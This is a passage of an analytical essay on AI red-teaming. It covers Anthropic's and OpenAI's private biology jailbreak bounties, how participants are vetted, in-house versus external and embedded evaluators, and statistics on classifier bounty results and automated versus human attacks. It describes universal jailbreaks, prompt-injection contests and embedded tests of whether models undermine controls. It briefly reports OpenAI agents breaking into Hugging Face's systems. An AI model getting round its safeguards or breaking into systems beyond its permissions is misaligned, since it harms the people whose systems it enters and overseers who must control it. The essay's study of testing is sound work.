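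The test is encouraging but limited support for selective entry. An organiser can admit people selectively and still get thousands of hours of work from a varied group. However, Anthropic ran no parallel round with unselected people on the same prototype, so nobody knows whether selection raised or lowered the number of findings. We also can't tell from the results whether selection kept out anyone dangerous, because any harm it prevented would not appear in them.

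### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began its own biology bounty in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get the agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions with a single jailbreak prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several different prompts. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success.

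OpenAI invited a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and considered applications from others with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants had to give their name and affiliation, summarize their track record, and submit a 150-word plan. They needed an existing ChatGPT account, and those accepted signed an NDA covering every prompt, reply, finding and message.

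OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with the same rewards and entry requirements, but a winning prompt now also had to avoid triggering moderation. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and limited testing to the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The top reward remained $25,000, but the terms no longer listed the $10,000 prize for a team using several prompts.

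On 9 July 2026, OpenAI turned these separate rounds into a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The higher reward applied to GPT-5.6, and to GPT-5.5 until testing on that model ended on 27 July. Applicants now state their name, affiliation and experience, and still sign an NDA. People who had applied for the GPT-5.5 round didn't have to apply again.

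| Date | Organiser | Target | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Filters not yet released | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | $25,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Its most advanced model, in a standing programme | $35,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in Codex | $25,000 |
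| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, in a standing programme | $50,000 |

It is unclear whether the programme covers OpenAI's newer models. In late October 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still named GPT-5.6 as the model in scope and $50,000 as the reward. In July it had said that the programme would cover its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards and that it would tell participating researchers about changes in scope. Participants may therefore know that they can attack Astra without the public knowing.

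In November, OpenAI announced higher payments for a separate programme, which covers conventional software vulnerabilities. An exceptional report there can now earn more than three times the biology reward, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

### What OpenAI lets anyone report

OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, and its scope shows which work the company opens to everyone and which it keeps private. OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety Bug Bounty in March and invited reports of indirect prompt injections that take over someone's agent and make it do harm or leak private information. The attack has to work at least half the time. OpenAI also pays for reports of other harmful actions by its agents, leaks of its own confidential information, and ways around its account restrictions and bans.

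OpenAI's public programme does not cover jailbreaks. Some, such as those that only make a model swear or repeat something easily found with a search engine, are too harmless to pay for. For jailbreaks that are too dangerous to collect from everyone, such as those involving biological risk, OpenAI directs researchers to its private campaigns.

This division makes sense for the dangerous findings. A prompt injection that leaks emails can hurt many people, but once OpenAI fixes it, the person who reported it has little left to misuse. Someone who has extracted help with a pathogen still has that help after the fix. Like Gray Swan's open contests, the public programme mostly pays for things that a product does.

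Hazard may not be OpenAI's only reason, though. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay comparing OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's schemes, quotes OpenAI's explanation that disallowed content is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". On that view, jailbreaks belong elsewhere because an engineer can't simply patch them. Google's bounty doesn't pay for jailbreaks either. Of the seven developers that the Future of Life Institute compared in July 2025, only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Some developers that leave jailbreaks out of their public programmes may not want to pay for them.

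### What the organisers check

The strongest argument for invitation-only bounties is that the organiser should know who holds a dangerous finding. The published entry requirements only partly achieve this.

| Programme | Competence check | Identity check | Loyalty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifier test | Stated experience, and written answers scored for skill | None described | None described, apart from a score for ethics |
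| Anthropic's standing bounty | Past experience, through an application | A HackerOne account | None described |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | Stated experience or track record | Name and a ChatGPT account | Affiliation, as stated by the applicant |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | None described | None described | None described |

All the invited programmes check competence, but they give identity less attention. OpenAI asks for a name without saying whether it asks for proof. Anthropic's published terms mention no passport or sanctions check, though HackerOne may know more about its members than Anthropic does, and whoever pays the winners may also learn who they are.

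None of these programmes documents a full loyalty check. OpenAI comes closest by asking applicants for their affiliation, which could reveal an obvious conflict, such as a job at a competitor, if they are honest. But its published questions don't cover other clients, funders or foreign governments. OpenAI also doesn't say whether or how it confirms affiliations, who vetted the people on its trusted list, or what the vetting involved.

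OpenAI may have had little time to check applicants in the early rounds. In July 2025, testing began the day applications closed, and in September it began the day after. OpenAI accepted people on a rolling basis, so it may have had longer to look at those who applied early, and late applicants may have started late. Still, a few days is enough to read a 150-word plan but probably not to investigate someone's finances.

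Anthropic's ethics score is unusual because it concerns character, which is closer to loyalty than to skill. It might have screened out applicants who were careless or boasted about causing harm. But a language model assigned the score from what applicants wrote about themselves, and a capable person with a hidden employer would presumably know how to write a good answer.

Organisers may screen people more thoroughly than their published accounts show, and they have a reason to keep the details private, since a description would help people get past the screening. But outsiders can't give them credit for undisclosed checks, and "vetted" in an announcement could mean only that somebody recognised the person's name.

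Anthropic does describe stricter vetting in another programme, for cybersecurity professionals who want to use its models with fewer safeguards. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the programme has three tiers. Individual researchers with a record of finding vulnerabilities can apply for the lowest, but only organisations can apply for the tier that allows red-teaming. The top tier is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member. That vetting may not include a loyalty check on every employee. But Anthropic can evidently require more of applicants when it gives them more access, and an organisation with contracts and a public record is easier to investigate than a stranger with an email alias.

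Even weak checks have some value. If a secret method appears online, an organiser with 183 active participants has far fewer people to ask than one that let anyone take part. In the first classifier test, Anthropic also required each report to include the identifiers of the messages behind it, so that it could find the original exchange in its records. An organiser can then connect a finding to an account, though it may still know little about the person using it.

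### How high to set the bar

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that private bounties are too hard for talented people without a track record to enter. It proposes letting them show their skill under an NDA in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive, with a language model helping to grade their attempts. It also recommends that developers take public submissions wherever possible.

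The proposal would help people like Gray Swan's Melbourne lawyer, but it improves only the competence check. A newcomer who excels in a harmless environment has shown they can break a model, which makes it more important to know what other motives they have.

An organiser that recruits from an open contest, as Gray Swan does, could wait until it is about to share dangerous questions, unreleased filters or an unguarded model before checking who the successful entrants are and whom they work for. It would then have fewer people to investigate thoroughly.

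How strictly an organiser should vet participants also depends on the model. If a model offers little more biology than a textbook, a participant who defeats its safeguards gains little, and the organiser can be less strict about who takes part. The same entry rules become riskier as models become more capable, even if the participants stay the same. An organiser can reconsider the rules when a short trial ends, and can stop the trial early if participants start to obtain something dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have both replaced short rounds with standing programmes that continue from one model to the next, so they would need to schedule that review. OpenAI does not require earlier applicants to reapply, which is convenient but means that people who applied when GPT-5.5 was the target can move on to its successors without restating even their affiliation.

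## The case for keeping the work in-house

A developer that doubts it can vet outsiders properly could use its own employees. It knows their legal names, sees their work every day and can dismiss them. Even if outsiders are better attackers, supporters of in-house testing can argue that a developer can safely show employees more, and that seeing more makes up for a good deal of missing talent.

### What employees can see

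An employee can attack a model before its training is finished, try versions without refusal training and see how every filter works. AI developers also keep changing their products, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the results of a one-off exercise may no longer apply after an update. In the bookshop, a shop assistant who knows that the manager rewrote the chatbot's instructions on Tuesday can test the new wording on Wednesday, but a student who came in for one afternoon in March can't. Employees can repeat a test every week without a new contract.

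Few people outside the large developers could run some of the tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, its researchers trained them further to see how dangerous a malicious person could make them that way. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outsiders rarely have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat such an experiment, so the company asked them to review its methods and results instead. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the final procedure.

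Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer may have used the model internally for months, and a model that resists control could already have done damage. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine through a chat window.

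Apollo uses this argument to ask for more access for outside testers, and it has a stake in the answer because it does such work. But the argument's premises also support in-house testing, since employees already have the access Apollo wants. Apollo says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into that AI company's systems. OpenAI's own staff presumably had all the access they needed, and the breach still happened, which suggests that access helps only if testers look in the right place.

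The other attraction is secrecy, because a dangerous jailbreak is less likely to leak if few people know it. Employees work under contracts and on company equipment, and the employer can usually see what they copied. But employees can still do harm. Trusted employees have betrayed their employers before, and Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks.

### From a finding to a fix

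Developers have disclosed little about how their own red teams work. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) complain that companies have little incentive to disclose much and that outside researchers have few opportunities to study these teams. The largest companies have dedicated teams, and other employees, often in responsible AI, user safety or legal compliance, run smaller tests throughout product development. Google's short documentary about its red team has had more than a million views, but the interview study of red-teaming practice mentioned earlier found small teams with many recent graduates, which suggests that the team in the documentary isn't typical.

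At OpenAI, internal teams generally choose the initial list of risks to test, according to Ahmad and colleagues, because they see the early results and know what the developers expect the model to be able to do. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. Testers may write attacks by hand, have an AI model generate them, or write a few examples and have software produce many more. OpenAI has used all three methods, and its automated in-house attacker is a recent example. Automation also reduces the time employees spend reading unpleasant output.

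OpenAI turns testers' findings into material it can reuse, as it did with its image generator, DALL-E 3. Testers found gaps in the safeguards against misleading images, sexual content and depictions of self-harm. After a campaign like this, OpenAI's staff have to decide whether each example falls under an existing policy and, if so, whether it violates that policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave.

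For some of the DALL-E 3 problems, OpenAI then used GPT-4 to generate a larger set of prompts from the ones the testers had written. DALL-E 3 receives its requests from a language model, and a checker built on GPT-4 determined whether that model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to be acceptable. OpenAI could repeat this test at any time, faster and more cheaply than bringing the testers back.

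Majumdar and colleagues recommend that developers keep a list of the problems found, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes haven't caused new ones. Without these steps, they say, red-teaming is "performative". Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems that red teams identify ever get fixed.

The company does all of this work itself, whoever found the problem. An in-house tester therefore saves time mainly at the start, because the report doesn't have to pass through a bounty office. An in-house tester may save little time over a contractor as quick as SecureBio. Keeping these decisions in-house also lets the company judge how serious its own failures are.

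### When the tester works for the seller

Suppose the bookshop's manager gets a bonus if the chatbot goes live before Christmas. On 20 December a shop assistant persuades the chatbot to give away a cookbook. The manager can protect the bonus without hiding this finding, by calling the problem minor and scheduling the repair for January.

The main objection to relying on employees is their potential conflict of interest. They may own shares in the company, or have colleagues who have spent a year working towards a launch that a serious finding could delay. Gillespie and colleagues add that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, or to raise concerns in public without breaking an NDA or the company's unwritten rules. A developer can add an expert on social harms to the team, but that expert would also work for the company.

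Four Microsoft researchers wrote the essay, and they state that it is not based on a particular empirical study or on inside information about their employer. It is therefore a careful list of things that could go wrong, and it does not measure how often they do. Its publication also suggests that employees of a large AI company can sometimes criticise red-teaming in public, at least when they write about the industry in general.

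California made a more specific accusation when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, but if the state proves them, they will be much better evidence of the conflict of interest than the essay is.

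An honest in-house team can also fail because its members resemble one another. Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming with the early years of social media, when companies asked their own engineers and other employees to decide which posts were harmful. Those companies often underestimated the harm that women and minorities faced. A team made up only of AI engineers could underestimate the same harms.

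Developers accept at least part of this criticism. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's comment that "no single research team" can explore every useful idea for an evaluation. Such a swap gives a developer skilled testers who don't depend on it for their salaries. But these testers work for a competitor, so they may have reason to make the developer's model look bad, or to go easy on it in the hope of the same treatment.

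### The strain on hired workers

Developers can also pass the work to data companies, often overseas, whose workers have less job security than salaried staff. Gillespie and colleagues see the same pattern in content moderation, where social media companies hired contractors to look at the worst material online. In Anthropic's early exercise, several hundred untrained crowdworkers wrote the attacks and judged how harmful the model's answers were, so they had to read those answers.

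Red-teaming may strain people differently from content moderation, because red-teamers have to think of something terrible and try to make it happen rather than react to what others have posted. To test a model's safeguards, a worker might play a sex trafficker or a racist for hours. Gillespie and colleagues call one possible result "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own ethics even for a good purpose. They admit that there is little research on red-teamers specifically. One study of people who work with harmful AI content found that red-teamers, moderators and data labellers face similar psychological difficulties, and doctors have diagnosed some moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder.

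Organisers can warn people about the content, encourage breaks and let them choose topics they can tolerate. Offering therapy isn't always enough, because a worker who fears losing the contract may not want to be seen using it. If nobody visits the on-call therapist, organisers may mistake reluctance for good health. NDAs have also kept workers from speaking up about their conditions.

These problems give a developer a reason to employ red-teamers, with sick leave and a manager who knows them. But it could also offer contractors decent terms, so the problems don't justify using only employees.

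### Outsiders the developer chooses

A company that can't judge itself fairly can bring in outsiders. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI selects them for each campaign according to the risks it wants to test. For GPT-4 it gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility of a model seeking power, while for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias in images. It also considers professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages. These criteria cover competence and variety of experience, but they don't include a loyalty check.

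Ahmad and colleagues say outsiders find risks nobody expected, look for ways past safeguards, supply specialist knowledge and give an independent opinion. During tests of GPT-4o's speech, for example, red-teamers found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built safeguards against this and a test that detects when the model departs from the approved voices. But Ahmad and colleagues also describe external red-teaming as expensive and no substitute for other kinds of assessment. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

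Independence is the weakest part of the case for outsiders, because the developer chooses them and usually offers to pay them. OpenAI says no payment depends on the result, but a firm that wants another contract still has a reason to please the developer. OpenAI's published contract excerpts also require assessors to get its written approval before they publish, and they treat the output of unreleased models, and whatever assessors discover by using them, as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has let several critical specialists publish their reports. An outsider under these terms may be freer than an employee, but still needs OpenAI's approval to publish a bad result about an unreleased model.

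Some assessors, such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, accept no payment for their risk assessments. But METR does accept free access to models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and couldn't do much of its work without that access. A developer that disliked its conclusions couldn't withhold a fee, but could still provide less access.

Government institutes have a better claim to independence because taxpayers fund them. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British institutes, as well as with METR, Apollo and another private firm, Pattern Labs. Outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. But government testers also need the developer to give them a model, and an institute that depends on goodwill for access may hesitate to embarrass the company.

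### Evaluators with a desk inside

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders something close to an employee's view. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow AI progress, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. These evaluators mostly assess risks rather than compete to find jailbreaks, but their work can be adversarial. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

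Both companies initially wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

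Anthropic reserves this access for the top level of a three-level scheme. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio started at this level by reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.

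OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and Transluce is examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project to test whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ in important ways.

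| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who lack prior approval |
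| Publishing | No veto over findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining limits | METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's pilot was much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks those conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects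 to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge. He quotes a rule that lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that information is missing, which is more than they usually learn about an in-house test, but they might not learn what it is.

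Embedded evaluators face more scrutiny of their interests than participants in bounty programmes usually do. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, and OpenAI's arrangements cover conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team must keep its work from colleagues at METR, even those on other projects with Anthropic. Anthropic also generally withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may work for its competitors. These precautions are a partial loyalty check, aimed mainly at evaluators who are too close to the developer or might carry secrets to a competitor.

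Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank doesn't pick its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably choose someone else next year.

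## Do paid outsiders find what in-house testers miss?

Developers that bring in outsiders usually hope they will notice what employees miss. In HackerOne's account of Anthropic's public challenge, a HackerOne staff member calls the outsiders' mindset "an essential complement" to the work of internal teams. That may well be true, but HackerOne makes its money by supplying the outsiders, and its account doesn't compare them with an internal team.

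A fair comparison of outsiders with an in-house team would give both the same version of the system, access, hours and definition of success. If the bookshop wanted to know whether the shop assistant or the student is better at talking its chatbot into discounts, for example, both would have to know the same amount about the chatbot's instructions, and the shop would have to decide in advance whether free delivery counts as a discount. No published study seems to meet all four conditions.

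Red-teaming has no standard measure of success, according to *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025). *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in Anthropic's early crowdwork exercise, where 324 people tried to make chatbots behave badly and rated their own success. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

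A precise definition can also hide results. In Anthropic's first classifier test, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten questions, and nobody found one. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) objected that even a method that worked on some of the questions would have revealed worrying gaps. In later tests, Anthropic counted any method that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions as a serious weakness. Under a similar rule, the first test would have produced several findings instead of none, though perhaps inflated ones.

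### What Anthropic's staff found that its crowd missed

The most direct evidence about employees also comes from the 2022 exercise, and it favours them. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, but Anthropic's researchers, attacking the models informally, found successful types of attack that are absent from the crowd's data. These included a class that worked on a model trained with human feedback to be harmless. The crowd also never tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models had learned some Python. Ganguli and colleagues think more people with specialist knowledge might have tried it.

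This comparison fails because the two groups had different access and the paper doesn't report how many hours the employees spent. The employees knew how Anthropic had trained the models, while the crowdworkers didn't know which of several models they were talking to. The crowdworkers were also very different from the specialists who enter today's contests, because Anthropic hadn't chosen them for their skill.

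Outsiders have also found things that employees had apparently missed, such as the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring systems and GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices. So each group sometimes finds what the other misses, but it is much harder to tell which finds more for the same effort.

### Invited testers and the public

In February 2025, Anthropic ran something close to a natural experiment, although it compared two kinds of outsiders and included no staff. After the invited testers had failed, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same kind of filters on a public website and let anyone attack it for a week. Entrants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards.

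Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, passed them all in the last two days. Anthropic decided that the pair, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another entrant's method borderline, partly because the method needed a lot of adjustment for some questions. The other two entrants had answered every question, but not with a single method. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

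In all, 13,960 people tried the system, in more than 800,000 chats. Anthropic and HackerOne both report 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, but those figures cover only people who passed at least one question.

| | Invited test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active, of 405 invited | 13,960, of whom 339 passed at least one question |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
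| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 by the 339; over 10,000 by everyone |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automated grading throughout |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Apparently 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

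The two groups attacked different filters, so the public's greater success doesn't show that they were better at finding flaws. The invited testers faced a prototype that blocked almost half of all requests, which presumably made it much harder to get past. The public seems to have faced the later version, which Sharma and colleagues trained on chemical weapons and which hardly affected ordinary users. The public also had fewer questions to answer and quicker feedback, though less time. Anthropic notes that the grader made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker, and that the company left the filters unchanged all week, when it would normally have responded to the attacks.

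Even without these differences, one success against none would be weak evidence, because the invited testers may have been unlucky. The public needed roughly 10,000 hours to find one universal jailbreak. If that was their true average, an equally good group would find nothing in the invited testers' 4,720 hours about 62% of the time. If only the 3,700 hours spent by the more successful entrants count, the figure falls to 28%.

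### Counting rare events

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes how participants in Anthropic's bounty attacked four newer sets of filters. As before, they had to find one method that worked on a list of questions, this time eight, and answers had to meet the half-detail standard. A method that produced more than five such answers counted as a serious weakness.

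Participants found 13 serious weaknesses in the first of these filter systems, in 695,000 queries. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours' work to find, by the finders' own estimates. The filters refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic, so bounty participants can find universal jailbreaks when filters are lenient enough to use in a real product. This is another reason to think the prototype's strictness, more than the choice of testers, explains why no one found any in the first test.

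The table shows the number of weaknesses per thousand queries for all four systems, with 95% Poisson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a count of rare events. For example, if participants find two weaknesses, the long-run average for a test of that size could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing both numbers by 226, the number of queries in thousands, gives the interval per thousand queries.

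| Filters | Model guarded | Queries | Serious weaknesses | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
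| A final version that also reads the model's internal signals | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The counts are too small to establish that the second system is substantially more robust than the first, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it. Its estimated rate is less than half the first's, but the interval for its two events is so wide that it contains the whole interval for the first system's 13. If the two systems were equally weak, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the second about one time in four. The five weaknesses in the third system are also little help in ranking the systems, since their interval overlaps all the others.

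Together, the three newer filters had eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest one, a result this good would occur about one time in 22. The newer filters as a group are therefore probably better than the oldest, but how they ranked among themselves could easily be luck.

All these calculations assume that each weakness was found independently of the others. If one participant found a method and submitted several versions of it, the true uncertainty is larger.

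Besides the filters, the guarded models also changed between tests, and before the third test Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and altered the rewards and the guidance for participants. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change of model matters much, because the filters provide most of the protection. The other changes probably made the later participants more effective, which would make the later filters look worse than they are.

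The number of queries is also only a rough measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues excluded participants if the filters had blocked 5% or fewer of their queries, because they might have been using the free access for something else. The count still includes harmless queries that the remaining participants sent while trying things out.

### What an unsuccessful bounty can miss

In the third system's bounty, participants made 569,000 queries, and none found a method that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, which took a lot of effort and automated tools.

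The paper's best evidence about what a bounty can establish is that a large one, with rewards of up to $35,000, didn't find the universal jailbreaks that existed for the third system. A developer that relied on the bounty alone could have truthfully told the public that hundreds of thousands of attempts had failed, but would have been wrong to call the system safe. An unsuccessful bounty shows only that its participants didn't find a way past the safeguards with the time, tools and rewards they had.

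The footnote doesn't identify the experts. Two of the paper's authors at Anthropic tested the filters themselves, and the acknowledgements list the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI as testers of various versions. Whoever the experts were, the bounty was not enough. The episode is a strong argument for in-house testing if they were employees, but it favours specialists chosen by the developer if they came from one of the other organisations.

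Cunningham and colleagues mention no such discovery for the fourth system. Bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries. As a rule of thumb, when something never happens in a number of tries, its true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number. The rate here could therefore be as high as one universal jailbreak per 66,000 queries, and a criminal with automated tools might well send that many. By the same rule, the rate for the bounty before the release of Claude Fable 5, which lasted more than 1,000 hours, could be as high as about one per 330 hours.

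Even these limits apply only to attackers like those in the bounty. They can't be used to estimate how quickly a better-equipped group would succeed, and the experts in the footnote were evidently better equipped.

### A few people find most of the weaknesses

In the 2022 exercise, about 50 of the roughly 300 crowdworkers made about 80% of the attacks. Some attacks were minor variations on a template, so this figure measures volume rather than skill. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated each worker's skill from how harmful the model's answers became, and they found that some workers were particularly effective.

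Recent results are more lopsided. In Anthropic's public challenge, only 2.4% of the 13,960 people who tried the system passed the first question, and four passed all eight. Results in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest were similarly uneven.

If talent is this rare, an organiser can either admit a very large crowd or become good at picking people. Suppose, as a rough estimate from the public challenge, that each new entrant has a one-in-3,500 chance of passing all eight levels. An organiser would need about 10,500 entrants to have a 95% chance of at least one winner. If it invited only 405 people at random from the same pool, the number Anthropic invited to its first test, its chance would be 11%. To reach 95% with 405 people, it would have to choose people about 26 times as likely to succeed as the average entrant.

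Most of the 13,960 were probably curious visitors who soon gave up, so an application form that picked up almost any sign of skill or persistence would help. The first question in the challenge was a good filter. About one in 85 of the 339 people who passed it went on to pass everything, and an organiser drawing from people like them would need only about 250 for the same 95% chance. The improvement is partly automatic, because nobody could win without passing the first question, but a qualifying round works the same way.

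An open qualifying round therefore gives a developer much of the reach of a large crowd for the price of a small one. As a competence check, though, it would fail someone who starts slowly but is brilliant later. The calculation also assumes that the same skills will work on the next system as on the last, which may not be true if the developer has changed its defences.

### People against software

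Developers also use software to write attacks, which raises the question of whether they still need a crowd. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of the two so far. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the two who organised the human side belonged to HackAPrompt, which runs contests of this kind. The team attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

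More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by planting prompt injections in simulated office and travel tasks. Each task had a particular model and defence, and an automated search attacked 29 of the same combinations. One language model wrote new attempts based on earlier ones and another scored them, for up to 800 queries.

The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios. The human participants as a group succeeded in all 29, though some of their successes must have been very rare, since the paper lists several of their success rates as 0.0%. The participants had less information than the search. They saw the models under false names and didn't know whether a defence was in place, while against some defences the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt.

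That result is impressive, but it depends on the crowd's size. Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, and the crowd got credit if any one of them succeeded. The search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would do noticeably better. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. So one run of the search was roughly as good as one strong person, and the crowd's lead probably came from many people trying different things.

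The software also failed more often against the systems that were harder to break, which are the ones where a developer most needs help. In a wider set of tests with no added defence, the search succeeded every time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini. With one defence added, its success rate against GPT-5 Mini fell to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would close the gap, but they didn't test this.

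*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) seems at first to contradict them. It found that automated attempts had higher success rates than manual ones on most of the same challenges. Manual attempts sometimes did better where a challenge called for creativity or a new approach. People who know how to automate an attack may also be more skilled to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation.

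The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* compares average success rates, and the average person in a crowd is not very good at attacking AI systems. Nasr and colleagues asked whether anyone in the crowd succeeded. A developer should usually care more about that, since a single successful attacker can share the method with everyone. But the average also matters if the developer wants to repeat a test cheaply every week, and software is the obvious choice for that.

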